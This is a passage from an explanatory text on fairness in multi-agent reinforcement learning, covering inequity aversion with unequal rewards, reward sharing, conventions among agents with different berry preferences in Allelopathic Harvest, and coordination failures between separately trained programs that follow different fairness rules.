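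The programs in these varied populations differed in how much they cared about each other's rewards, but an apple was worth 1 to each of them. The angle stays the same if everyone's rewards double, but it changes if only one player's rewards double, even when nobody behaves differently. Demir and colleagues set the target at 45°, so a program that earns more per apple than the others will miss the target unless it picks fewer apples.

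### Two prisoners, one with five more years

Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem using the two prisoners mentioned earlier, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, and each cell lists the first-time offender's payoff first.

| | Repeat offender silent | Repeat offender confesses |
|---|---|---|
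| **First offender silent** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First offender confesses** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Confessing always saves either prisoner one year, as in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the repeat offender exploits the first offender by confessing while the first offender stays silent, the repeat offender serves five years and the first offender serves three. Anyone who takes the lower payoff as a sign of cooperation will mistake the repeat offender for the cooperator.

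Inequity aversion makes this worse. If both prisoners stay silent, the repeat offender serves five years more than the first offender. Confessing would save the repeat offender a year and reduce the gap to two years, so it raises an envious repeat offender's utility by 1 + 3α. The gain is the same if the first offender confesses, since the gap then falls from eight years to five. The repeat offender serves more time in every outcome and so never feels guilt, which means no choice of α and β makes silence the better move. Without the extra five years, a β above 1/3 would be enough to stop either prisoner from confessing against a silent partner.

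The proposed remedy is to score each player on a scale from their own worst outcome, 0, to their own best, 1. The first offender's payoffs run from −3 to 0 and the repeat offender's from −8 to −5, so the extra five years disappear:

| | Repeat offender silent | Repeat offender confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First offender silent** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| **First offender confesses** | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

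The two positions are now identical. Demir and colleagues use these scores only to compare players, so the prisoners still care about their actual sentences. If both stay silent, their scores are equal. A repeat offender who confesses while the partner stays silent is now ahead by 1, so confessing is worth 1 − β, and a β above 1 removes the temptation to confess.

Scaling works perfectly in the example because the conviction adds the same amount to every outcome. It also removes differences in units, as when one player's payoffs are all three times as large, but other differences remain. Demir and colleagues reproduce four unequal Prisoner's Dilemmas from earlier research, and scaling makes the players' positions identical in only two of them. In one of the other two, mutual cooperation gives the first player 10, on a range of 2 to 13, and the second player 13, on a range of 2 to 15. Their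 scaled scores are 0.73 and 0.85, so a method that penalises gaps between scores would still penalise the players when both cooperate.

### Coins and apples

The experiments use two simulated worlds. In one, Coins, a red program and a blue program move around a grid where coins of both colours appear. A program gains 1 for each coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other program's colour, the other program loses 2. They cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour. If both take whatever they find, their average reward is zero.

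Harvest has ten programs and apples worth 1 each, with the same kind of regrowth as before. Here the beam removes another program from the world for 25 steps instead of fining it. Programs cooperate by leaving apples alone where few remain.

Demir and colleagues made two unequal versions of each world:

| World | Unequal rewards | Unequal actions |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | One program earns 1.5 per coin and loses 3 when the other takes one of its colour. The other program earns 0.5 and loses 1. | When one particular program takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps. |
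| Harvest | Five programs earn 1.5 per apple and five earn 0.5. | Five programs have a wider beam. |

In the unequal-reward version of Coins, two programs that cooperate fully and collect equally many coins still earn rewards in a ratio of three to one. If the rewards arrive steadily, the high earner's angle is about 18° and the low earner's is about 72°, so both miss the 45° target by the same amount. The low earner can easily narrow the gap by taking one of the high earner's coins, which gives it 0.5 and reduces the high earner's reward by 3. Training a program to avoid unequal rewards therefore gives it an extra incentive to take the other program's coins, which the designers want to prevent.

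### Three changes

First, Demir and colleagues scale each program's recent earnings to its own range before comparing them:

scaled earnings = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

Both methods then use the scaled earnings in place of the raw ones. This also fixes a problem the angle method has with negative earnings. It gives the same angle, −45°, to a program that gets 1 while the others lose 1 and to a program that loses 1 while the others get 1, even though these outcomes are opposites. Scaled earnings are never negative, so the two cases no longer get the same angle.

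The second change multiplies each program's concern for fairness by its own weight, φᵢ. This is meant to hold programs to a stricter standard when their actions affect others more, much as progressive taxes take a larger share from people who earn more. In Harvest, envy and guilt have a weight of 6 for high earners and 4 for low earners.

The researchers chose these weights by hand for each world, and it isn't always obvious which player should get the larger one. In the version of Coins where one program can make its own colour appear, that program received the smaller weight. Its ability was a handicap because its selfish partner took most of the extra coins.

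The third change is in how programs learn what the others are earning. The older methods require every program to know everyone's earnings, even if it can see only a small part of the world. Now a program learns the scaled earnings of those within view. For those out of view, it takes the most recent estimate held by a program it can see, so information spreads as the programs move. This makes a difference only in Harvest, since each program in Coins can see the whole grid. The method also relies on honest reports, which people might not give if they could gain from looking poor.

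### What the programs learned

The researchers trained the programs for about five million steps and repeated each experiment ten times. In Coins with unequal rewards, programs with no concern for fairness took every coin they could and averaged returns near zero. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but the high earner in particular kept taking the other's coins. With the three changes, both programs learned to collect only their own coins. The angle method helped little in its original form but much more after the changes.

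In Harvest with unequal rewards, selfish programs overharvested, and low earners fired at others more than high earners did. Under ordinary inequity aversion, low earners incurred such heavy penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving, and high earners collected all the remaining apples. This looked like a success when measured by how evenly the high earners' rewards were spread over time, because half of the competition was inactive.

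The angle method failed in a different way. High and low earners hit others about equally often, but high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that low earners were aiming at high earners, since removing one brings the group closer to equal rewards. After the three changes, low earners kept harvesting, and high earners were no longer removed more often than other players.

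The changes also helped where the programs differed in their actions. Cooperation developed much faster in Coins. In Harvest, ordinary inequity aversion had raised returns but widened the gap between programs with wide beams and those with standard ones, and the new version closed that gap.

These results clearly show that comparing raw rewards can backfire. They are less clear about which of the three changes fixed the problem, because the experiments introduce them together. In Harvest with unequal beams, the two types of program had similar ranges of recent earnings, so correcting for different ranges can't explain the improvement there. The hand-set weights may account for much of it.

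### What own-range scaling assumes

In the prisoners' example, the range runs from the worst possible sentence to the best, but in the simulated worlds it runs from the slowest to the fastest rate at which a program has earned rewards so far. A program that has never collected more than two apples in quick succession therefore gets a perfect score for two, even if a luckier or more skilful one could have collected five. The ranges settled early in training, so this may not have mattered much in these experiments. It would matter more in a world where some players never get a chance to find out how well they could do.

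Giving every player the same range also amounts to an interpersonal comparison, as it did for Ruth and Colin. The comparison does less harm here because all the players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and it is needed only to keep the fairness term from penalizing programs that already behave well. When people disagree about which outcome to aim for, the choice of scale can determine whose preferred outcome is chosen.

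Demir and colleagues' definition of an asymmetric social dilemma excludes such disagreements because it still requires every player's payoffs to satisfy the original inequalities. The film choice does not meet this requirement, as shown earlier, so it falls outside the definition. One program may earn 0.5 per apple and another 1.5, but both are rewarded for collecting the same apples, and both benefit from a healthy orchard.

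Applying inequity aversion to the film choice anyway gives mixed results. With the original payoffs of 3 and 2, Colin's payoff from a shared romance becomes 2 − α. If α is above 2, he would rather go to the comedy alone and get 0, and Ruth would likewise rather go to the romance alone than share the comedy. They would end up apart because neither would accept 2 while the other got 3. Hughes and colleagues got their best results in the orchard with an α of 5, which is above this threshold.

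Smoothing earnings over many evenings would help. With each evening counted as one step, the gap in recent earnings would grow to about 9 points if Ruth and Colin always saw the romance, but stay at about half a point if they took turns. A moderate dislike of inequality would therefore favour taking turns. This is only a calculation, since neither Coins nor Harvest includes such a choice.

### Sharing the rewards

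Another approach changes the definition of a social dilemma. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) start by choosing a welfare function, usually the sum of all payoffs. A game is then a social dilemma if three things hold:

- The group's welfare rises whenever any player switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do.
- Each player sometimes does better by defecting.
- Everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

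This definition doesn't require symmetry, but it explicitly compares payoffs between people. If we multiply Bill's payoffs in the cap game by ten, as in the earlier example, his cooperation lowers the sum. The game is no longer a social dilemma on this definition, although he and Rose face the same temptations as before. The classification also depends on the welfare function. If welfare means the payoff of the worst-off player, Chicken still counts as a social dilemma but the Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because a player who gives in the cap game while the other keeps lowers the worst payoff from 1 to 0.

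Willis and colleagues propose that players solve these dilemmas by agreeing in advance to share their rewards. Each keeps a proportion s and divides the rest equally among the others. In the original cap game, giving a cap lowers Bill's reward by 1 and raises Rose's by 3. If both keep a proportion s, Bill loses s by giving and receives 3(1 − s) from Rose's gain. He does better by giving if s is below 3/4, whatever Rose does. The largest share that players can keep while still preferring to cooperate measures how severe the dilemma is.

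*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates this share for groups of seven learning programs. It was about 29% in a version of Harvest and 25% in Cleanup. One program in Cleanup became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and got its reward from its share of what the others picked. All the programs had the same abilities and rewards, and Willis and colleagues leave different types of agent to future work.

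Their earlier paper does consider a game with unequal rewards. It triples Bill's payoffs, so that the swap gives him 9 and Rose 3. It also makes his payoff from taking both caps very slightly smaller, so that his cooperation still raises the total. Each player can keep half of their own payoff. Of the other half, Bill has to give Rose at least one-eighteenth of his payoff to make her cooperate, but he can't keep the remaining eight-eighteenths, or he would be tempted to defect. If Rose gets that whole half, both end up with 6, and Bill could object that he started with three times as much.

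Willis and colleagues suggest that a third party, whom they call the lawyer, could hold the surplus and pay it out to those who cooperate. In their example, Bill would end up with 8 and Rose with 4. Another arrangement preserves the original ratio, with roughly 9 for Bill and 3 for Rose. Even after the players remove the temptation to defect, they still have to bargain over how to divide the total of 12.

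The film choice is not a social dilemma under this definition either, because one player's cooperation can sometimes turn a shared evening into two separate ones and lower the total payoff. This is true whether "cooperate" means conceding or going to a particular film. If Ruth and Colin shared their payoffs equally, they would no longer disagree, but they would still have to choose the same film.

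Willis and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty in a three-player game where total reward is highest if exactly two players cooperate. Equal sharing can make all three of these outcomes equilibria, but the players still need a shared signal to choose between them. Without one, they have to agree on an outcome and then design transfers to support it. Transfers also require a currency that everyone values equally.

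### Multiplying instead of adding

Xu and colleagues keep the symmetrical definition of a social dilemma but change what the programs aim for. They maximise the sum of the logarithms of everyone's payoffs, which comes to the same thing as maximising the product, as the Nash rule does. Each program can give less weight to the others than to itself:

objective = log(own payoff) + α × sum of log(others' payoffs)

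This α measures altruism, not envy. When α is 0, the program considers only its own reward, and when α is 1, it gives everyone equal weight. In a game where T is larger than R, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once α reaches (log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

Like the Nash rule, this objective is unaffected by differences in units, because tripling a program's reward per apple adds the same constant whatever the programs do. Own-range scaling achieves something similar but needs an estimate of each program's best and worst results. Logarithms, though, depend on where the scale starts and require every payoff to be above zero. The cap game's sucker's payoff is 0, so we have to add a constant to all the payoffs first. The required α is 0.16 if we add 1 and 0.28 if we add 10. Having no apples is a natural zero, but a program that expects almost none then has an enormous influence on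 the objective.

Xu and colleagues tested this objective in Cleanup with seven programs. When the goal for all seven was to maximize the sum of rewards, they collected about 40 apples per run, and only two learned to harvest. When the goal was to maximize the product, they collected about 120, divided fairly evenly.

A group that actually maximised the sum could not collect fewer apples than one that maximised something else, so the result must come from how the programs learn. A program rewarded for the group's total is rewarded for apples it did nothing to produce, so it has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. The fair objective reduces this problem by measuring each gain relative to what the player already expects. Among the fair programs, those with an α of 0.7 collected the most apples, and the fully altruistic ones, with an α of 1, did worst on both total and equality.

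The programs learned separately, and their different starting places mattered because the runs were short, but every apple was worth the same to each program. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that seven programs put little pressure on the supply because apples were plentiful. The experiment therefore doesn't test the objective's main theoretical advantage when rewards are unequal.

The objective would at least give Ruth and Colin a reason to take turns, though they would still have to agree on whose film comes first. It applies the logarithm to each player's expected total rather than to each evening separately, so it favors the option with the higher product of their average rewards per evening. That product is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 for an even mixture of films and 3 × 2 = 6 for always seeing the same one.

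## Twenty-four agents that prefer different berries

The programs in Coins and Harvest could earn different amounts per coin or apple, but they all benefited from the same behaviour. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) gave 24 programs different tastes, so that they disagreed about what to grow. Their simulation is an early large-scale version of the film choice. With two tastes and two colours of berry, it has the same strategic structure as Bach or Stravinsky, but the programs also have to learn how to carry out their choices.

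### The berry field

Allelopathic Harvest is a grid world with 685 berry plants in five colours. An episode lasts 8,000 steps and starts with equal numbers of each colour, all unripe. Each agent is a program that gets a reward of 2 for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 for eating any other ripe berry. In the standard version, six agents favour each of four colours and none favours the fifth. After an agent eats a berry, the plant has to ripen again, and it ripens faster if more plants in the field share its colour.

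Agents can fire a planting beam that changes the colour of an unripe plant. Planting earns no immediate reward and uses steps the agent could have spent eating. The agent turns the colour it last planted, so others nearby can see which colour it has been planting. Agents can also zap each other with another beam, which removes the target for 200 steps.

A later version of the world has a simpler ripening rule, which makes the incentives easier to calculate. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a field of 348 red, green and blue plants, with eight agents that prefer red and eight that prefer green. At each step, an unripe plant ripens with a probability of five in a million for every plant of its colour in the field. The table shows what happens every 100 steps if the agents eat berries as soon as they ripen and both groups eat the same number, choosing their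 favourites where they can.

| Field | Berries that ripen | Reward of the red group | Reward of the green group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of each colour | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Half red, half green | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All red | 61 | 61 | 30 |
| All green | 61 | 30 | 61 |
| All blue | 61 | 30 | 30 |

Any single colour is better for both groups than the even mixture at the start. The groups disagree about red and green just as Ruth and Colin disagree about films. An all-blue field treats them equally, but switching to red would double the red group's reward without reducing the green group's. Dividing the field in half gives the same rewards as all blue. In the original world, a divided field would be worse than conceding, because the ripening rate there rises more than proportionally with the number of plants.

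Once the field is all red, an agent that prefers green has little reason to plant green. If it replants ten plants green, the field loses 3.4 red berries every 100 steps and gains 0.05 green ones. Even if the agent eats every green berry, it gains 0.1 in reward and loses about 0.2 from its share of the missing red berries. Köster and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that single-colour fields are Nash equilibria, assuming that one agent can change only a small part of the field and that its taste is not extremely strong.

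### Tastes and conventions

The researchers define a group's objective as the equilibrium, or set of equilibria, that gives the highest expected reward to agents with that group's taste. If U(E) is the expected reward of an agent in group g under equilibrium E, the objective is:

G(g) = all equilibria E for which U(E) ≥ U(E′), whatever other equilibrium E′ is

The groups' objectives conflict when they have no equilibrium in common. This definition uses only each group's ranking of the equilibria, so it does not require comparing one group's gains with another's.

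The paper borrows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between unconditional preferences, which guide an agent when it has no need to take others into account, and conditional preferences, which depend on what it expects others to do. Ruth's unconditional preference is for the romance, but if she expects Colin to go to the comedy, she prefers to go there too. In the berry field, an agent that likes green may come to plant red because most others do.

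To detect a convention, Köster and colleagues compare the field with how it would look if every agent planted only its favourite colour. They assume that all agents are equally able to plant, so the predicted share of each colour is the share of agents that prefer it. For groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, the predicted shares are 46%, 21%, 17% and 17%, with none of the fifth colour. The further the actual shares are from these, the more the agents' behaviour counts as conventional. Agents that eat without ever planting do not affect the measure.

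The measure can mislead when nobody plants. With four equal groups, the prediction is 25% for each favourite colour and none of the fifth, but an untouched field has 20% of each, so the two differ even though no agents have coordinated. The spread of one colour, with agents planting it against their own taste, is therefore better evidence of a convention, and the researchers also recorded this.

### Learning by habit

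Game theorists often explain conventions through reasoning, as when two people each work out where the other will expect to meet. Köster and colleagues wanted to know whether habit alone could produce conventions. Their agents used model-free reinforcement learning. Methods of this kind, such as Q-learning, rely on past rewards and do not plan ahead with a model of the world. The researchers compare this to the philosopher David Hume's example of two men who row a boat together without promising each other anything. The men can find a common rhythm by trial and error, but if the wind changes they have to find a new one the same way.

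Each agent had its own neural network, which started with random settings and learned only from that agent's observations and rewards. No agent was given the ripening rule or the other agents' tastes. The researchers varied whether the field started with one colour or five, and whether the agents had the same taste or different ones.

| Field at the start | Tastes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | all the same | highest |
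| One colour | four equal groups | as many berries eaten as above |
| Five colours | all the same | lower |
| Five colours | four equal groups | lowest |

When the field started in a single colour, agents with different tastes learned not to plant or zap. They could keep a convention that favoured one group, but creating one was much harder.

Free riding made agents with the same taste do worse when they started with five colours. They stopped planting once one colour covered about 58% of the field. More planting would have benefited all of them, but each did better by eating while others planted.

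Different tastes added a start-up problem, because an agent that plants red early on may waste its time if others are turning the same plants green or yellow. The four groups undid each other's work, zapped each other more, and ate far fewer berries. The two problems correspond to the two motives for defecting in a social dilemma, which are fear at the start that too few others will join in and greed once enough have.

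A large group with the same preference can overcome the start-up problem. The researchers varied the number of agents that preferred yellow and divided the rest equally among three other colours. In the seven runs where agents ate many berries, yellow had spread widely and most agents preferred it. But in some other runs with a large yellow group, agents still ate few berries.

Agents that got the same reward from every colour came closer to planting a single colour, and earned more, than agents with different tastes. Agents with different tastes also came closer to a single colour when the researchers disabled zapping. Agents zapped more when walls confined them to separate quarters of the field.

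### Which colour won

In a longer experiment, the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members, and the largest preferred red. Each group first learned to plant its own colour, and green and yellow persisted for a while, though red was more common. Then the blue group began to plant red, support for yellow collapsed, and the yellow group began to plant red too. The amount of planting fell throughout, which suggests that the agents were replacing each other's plantings less.

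Red therefore won although 13 of the 24 agents preferred something else. Those 13 also benefited from the faster ripening, but they got a reward of 1 from each red berry while the agents that preferred red got 2. The agents had no way to transfer rewards, so the red group could not compensate the others. Köster and colleagues do not report each group's total reward, so the size of the gap is unknown.

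This outcome agrees with the utilitarian rule if a unit of reward counts the same for everyone. When each agent eats one berry, an all-red field gives a total reward of 35, while a field of the five-member group's favourite colour gives 29 and a field of either other colour gives 28. The colours tie under the egalitarian rule, because the worst-off agents get 1 in every case. But the agents were not following either rule, and other experiments show that the colour with the highest total does not always win.

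In one of these, the researchers gave all 24 agents a preference for red and started them in an all-yellow field. The agents did not establish red and kept getting 1 per berry instead of 2, because turning the field red would have required many of them to plant at once, and the early planters would have gained little. So a convention can survive even when every agent would prefer the same alternative.

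In another experiment, the four groups were of equal size and one colour was brighter than the others. Whichever colour the researchers brightened tended to spread, even though brightness had nothing to do with how much any group stood to gain. Students in the coordination experiments chose an obvious label less reliably when their tastes differed, but brightness worked on these agents despite their different tastes. It probably worked because the networks add up visual signals and so respond more strongly to bright objects.

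When 8 agents shared the field with a group of 16 that preferred a different berry, the smaller group could still shift the field towards its own colour if it valued its favourite far more than other berries. This may be because agents with strong tastes had more reason to keep planting. The larger group is unlikely to have been making a concession to those with more at stake, since no agent observed another's rewards.

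The researchers had also expected that a few enthusiasts would help a group by planting first. They compared a group whose members valued their favourite berry at 2 to 5 with two groups whose members all valued theirs at 3. The average value was the same, but the uniform groups generally did better.

A fairer arrangement would be to take turns. If the field with 16 agents were red in half of the episodes and green in the other half, each group would average about 45 every 100 steps, compared with 30 from a permanent split. Köster and colleagues did not test this, but one experiment suggests that their agents would have struggled with it. They trained 12 networks, of which 5 preferred red, 3 blue, 2 green and 2 yellow, and filled the 24 places at random for each episode. The most common taste could therefore change from one episode to the next, but the agents did not learn to notice this and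 settle on a suitable colour each time.

### Learning what others punish

The original agents had to learn a convention mainly from how it affected their own rewards. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave agents a more direct way to learn what the group expected. Their version of the field had three berry colours and two equal groups of agents, one preferring red and the other green. A first zap froze an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards removed it for a while and reduced its reward by 10.

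The method works as follows:

1. Whenever one agent has another within range, it either zaps it or does not. All agents have access to a record of these events.
2. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish the agent in view.
3. An agent gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it does not.

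Agents show the colour they last planted and usually turn grey after eating, so a classifier can learn to recognise both free riders and agents planting an unpopular colour.

Across 20 runs, the most common colour covered more than half of the field on average, and total reward rose even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Agents did not zap noticeably more than before, but they aimed more of their zaps at agents who departed from the convention. This helps explain why disabling the beam had been useful in the earlier study, where agents had no shared idea of what to punish and often used the beam to get rid of competitors.

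The method amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears by chance early in training, so some runs settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their agents might adopt only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this useful for modelling human societies, where many norms are unfair, but risky in systems that people intend to use.

The more recent *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn a group's norms in this way. The model is a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place, where a hidden rule sets, for example, which door to use or how to queue. The other characters follow simple programs, and a red cross appears on anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete tasks in new episodes without breaking it. The models tested included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol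 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best succeeded in 55.3% of episodes.

The models sometimes corrected themselves after being punished, but they learned little from seeing others punished, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues' agents relied on that information. Li and colleagues chose arbitrary rules so that the models could not already know them. They also fixed the rules in advance, so the newcomer has to discover a convention but does not help decide whose preferences it serves.

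### Joining someone else's convention

The berry field became a standard test through Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for measuring how well agents cope with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) included a version with 16 agents and three colours. In the 2022 edition, researchers train agents in the field and then place them in three situations with programs they have never met:

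- Four agents that prefer red join twelve programs that mostly plant green.
- Four agents that prefer red join twelve programs that mostly plant red.
- Fourteen agents, most of which prefer red, receive two visitors that plant either red or green.

In the first situation, Agapiou and colleagues say that the newcomers "must acquiesce" to green. In the last, the residents are supposed to punish visitors that plant a colour other than the established one. The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, so it measures how well four outnumbered agents do for themselves in a green field. A convention that divided the benefits more evenly would improve the score only if it raised those agents' own rewards.

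The field was one of four worlds in a 2023 competition, according to the contest's page on AIcrowd. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed the entries of 23 teams across 51 test situations. The organisers had labelled each situation with the social skills it required, such as following a convention or returning a favour. Tešić and colleagues used these labels to estimate which skills each entry had.

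Some low-scoring entries appeared to be better at following conventions than some high-scoring ones. The leading entries did especially well in situations that did not require such skills, and the winner used hand-written rules tailored to each world. A high total score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can fit in with others. The skill estimates are also uncertain, because few situations required some of the skills. They cover all four worlds together, so they do not show how well agents handled conflicting tastes over berries.

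### Adding fairness to the training

If learning by habit does not produce a fair convention, a designer can try to reward fairness directly. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, using a version of the field where one group prefers red berries and the other blue. Half of each group can move only every second turn, and the researchers wanted to reduce this disadvantage.

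They started with a standard training method, Proximal Policy Optimization, and added a penalty for differences in reward between fast and slow agents. One part of the penalty depends on what the agents have already earned, and the other on what their networks predict they will earn. With the best settings, the gap between fast and slow agents fell by 50% to 60%.

Under the policy with the smallest overall gap, fast agents received 56% less reward than under ordinary training, and slow agents, whom the penalty was meant to help, received 53% less. The gap is defined as a difference in rewards, so halving everyone's reward would by itself halve the gap, and this may account for most of the improvement.

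The fairness measures also don't depend on which colour wins. One compares all fast agents with all slow agents, and each set is half red-lovers and half blue-lovers. In an all-red field, red-lovers would get twice as much reward per berry as blue-lovers, but the gap between fast and slow agents would be the same as in an all-blue field. Another measure compares fast and slow agents within each taste group, so it leaves out differences between the groups. To make the choice of colour fair, a designer would have to include those differences in the penalty and decide whether a reward of 2 is worth as much to one group as to the other.

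## Separately trained programs with different ideas of fairness

Designers who want their programs to be fair may choose different fairness rules. Suppose two companies each train a program to negotiate for them, and the programs first meet after training. Unlike the agents in the berry field, they have had no chance to adapt to each other. Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when programs that learned to cooperate with other partners are paired with each other.

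### Where fairness rules can conflict

In their classification, a coordination problem is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria, where players who aim for different ones get an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal. The table gives an example of each kind, in which both players get 0 if they choose different options.

| Kind of game | Both choose the first option | Both choose the second option | What impartial rules favour |
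|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | either option |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | a fair coin |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | depends on the rule |

In pure coordination, the players have identical interests and only need a way to pick the same option, whereas in a bargaining problem they prefer different equilibria. A bargaining problem is symmetric if, for every available pair of payoffs, the reversed pair is also available. Flipping a fair coin then treats both players alike, and no alternative ranks higher under any of the four rules described earlier.

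In the asymmetric example, the film choice with unequal stakes, maximising the total payoff means choosing the romance, maximising the worse-off player's payoff means choosing the comedy, and following the Nash rule means tossing a fair coin. Two designers can both be impartial and still train their programs to aim for incompatible outcomes.

Fairness rules do exclude some equilibria. If one equilibrium pays the two players 15 and 10 and another pays them 1 and 11, Stastny and colleagues consider the second unreasonable because no impartial rule would prefer it. Its higher payoff is 11 rather than 15, and its lower payoff is 1 rather than 10. This comparison assumes that both players' payoffs are in the same units. Even then, if the players can use a lottery, the egalitarian rule would choose the second equilibrium one time in three, which gives each player an average of 10⅓.

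### Four games and two ways to learn

The researchers used two games with a single obvious way to cooperate and two without one:

| Game | Social dilemma | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | no |
| Coin Game | yes | no |
| Repeated film choice with unequal stakes | no | yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | yes | yes |

The Coin Game is the Coins world described earlier, with equal rewards. In the asymmetric version, two coins appear at a time. The players can collect the "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". The total reward is highest if they always go for the cooperation coin. A rule that also takes equality into account would let the player who gains less from the cooperation coin sometimes take a disagreement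 coin.

One of the two learning methods was LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to increase its own reward and treats the other player's policy as fixed. LOLA also takes into account how its adjustment will affect what the other player learns next. The change in program 1's policy is:

change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

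Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine the two policies, V₁ and V₂ are the programs' expected total rewards, and δ and η control the size of the steps. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second term, the last factor measures how changing program 1 alters the direction in which program 2 will learn, and the factor before it measures how much changing program 2 affects program 1's expected total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second term lets a program learn that rewarding cooperation makes its partner more cooperative.

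LOLA has no explicit fairness rule. The other method, a version of tit for tat, needs one:

1. The designer chooses a welfare function, and the program learns a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises it.
2. The program also learns a punishment policy that makes the other player's reward as low as possible.
3. During play, it compares the partner's reward from each move with what the partner would have got from the cooperative move.
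4. If the partner gains by departing from the cooperative policy, the program punishes it for a while and then returns to cooperating.

The researchers tried only two welfare functions. One was the sum of rewards, and the other was the sum minus a penalty for differences in recent earnings.

In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues say they chose these two largely because standard learning methods can maximise them.

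### Results with unfamiliar partners

The researchers compared self-play, in which programs play the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they play partners from other training runs. To compare different games, they used a normalised score. For each welfare function, it is:

(welfare achieved − welfare after a breakdown) / (best possible welfare − welfare after a breakdown)

A pair of programs gets the highest of these values as its score. Suppose the two functions are the sum of the payoffs and the lower payoff. Always seeing the romance maximises the sum, and always seeing the comedy maximises the lower payoff, so each scores 1. Separate evenings score 0. Deciding by a fair coin scores only 0.9 because the Nash rule, which ranks it first, is not one of the two functions.

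In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, separately trained programs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play when they had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones.

The working draft gives the average payoffs in the film choice from 40 training runs:

| Programs | Ruth's payoff | Colin's payoff |
|---|---|---|
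| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit for tat, both maximising the sum, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit for tat, both averse to inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit for tat, one of each, trained separately | 0 | 0 |

The LOLA averages imply that programs trained together met about 90% of the time, and programs trained separately about 45% of the time. If Ruth and Colin each randomised on their own, as in the mixed equilibrium, Ruth would expect a payoff of 1.33 and Colin 0.67. On average, the separately trained programs did no better than players with no way to coordinate.

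Most LOLA pairs had settled on one of three patterns in training: always the romance, always the comedy, or alternation. These match the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules, although nobody had given the programs a rule. A program can therefore acquire something like a standard of fairness by accident. Stastny and colleagues add that LOLA would also fail to coordinate in the symmetric film choice, so an obvious fair solution does not ensure coordination if the programs do not learn to look for it.

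Some of the contrast is weaker than it looks. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all LOLA programs learned roughly egalitarian behaviour. The researchers labelled the programs that came slightly closer to the highest total payoff "utilitarian", and found that pairing programs from different groups caused little extra failure. In the film choice, they discarded tit-for-tat programs that were meant to maximise the sum but had learned the egalitarian outcome. This makes agreement between programs with the same rule look more reliable.

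### When fairness looks like defection

The tit-for-tat programs with different rules scored 0 in the film choice because one always went to the romance and the other always went to the comedy. Neither program gained from this, so neither counted the other's choice as defection or punished it, and they had no other way to respond.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, a program can treat a different fairness rule as cheating. The player who gains less from cooperation coins may be averse to inequality and take a disagreement coin to even out the payoffs. For a partner that maximises the sum of their payoffs, cooperating means that both players go for the cooperation coin, so it punishes the other player for gaining by doing something else.

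The normalised score was 0.12 with the rules assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. This is probably because the conflict arises only when the player who gains less cares about equality. When the player who gains more cares about equality, it would let its partner take extra coins, but the partner does not try to.

### A set of acceptable rules

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. A norm here consists of acceptable policies, a test for violations and a punishment. The modified tit-for-tat program works as follows:

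1. The designer gives it a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one.
2. The program picks one, at random or in order of preference, and plays accordingly.
3. If the partner departs from the expected behaviour, the program first checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function.
4. If so, it does not punish, but picks again from its own set.
5. If the partner is simply defecting, it punishes as before.

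Suppose both programs in the film choice accept either film, detect a disagreement after one evening, and then pick again at random. They have an even chance of matching each time, so on average they spend one evening apart before they settle on a film. If each switched to the other film after every miss instead of picking at random, they could keep missing each other forever.

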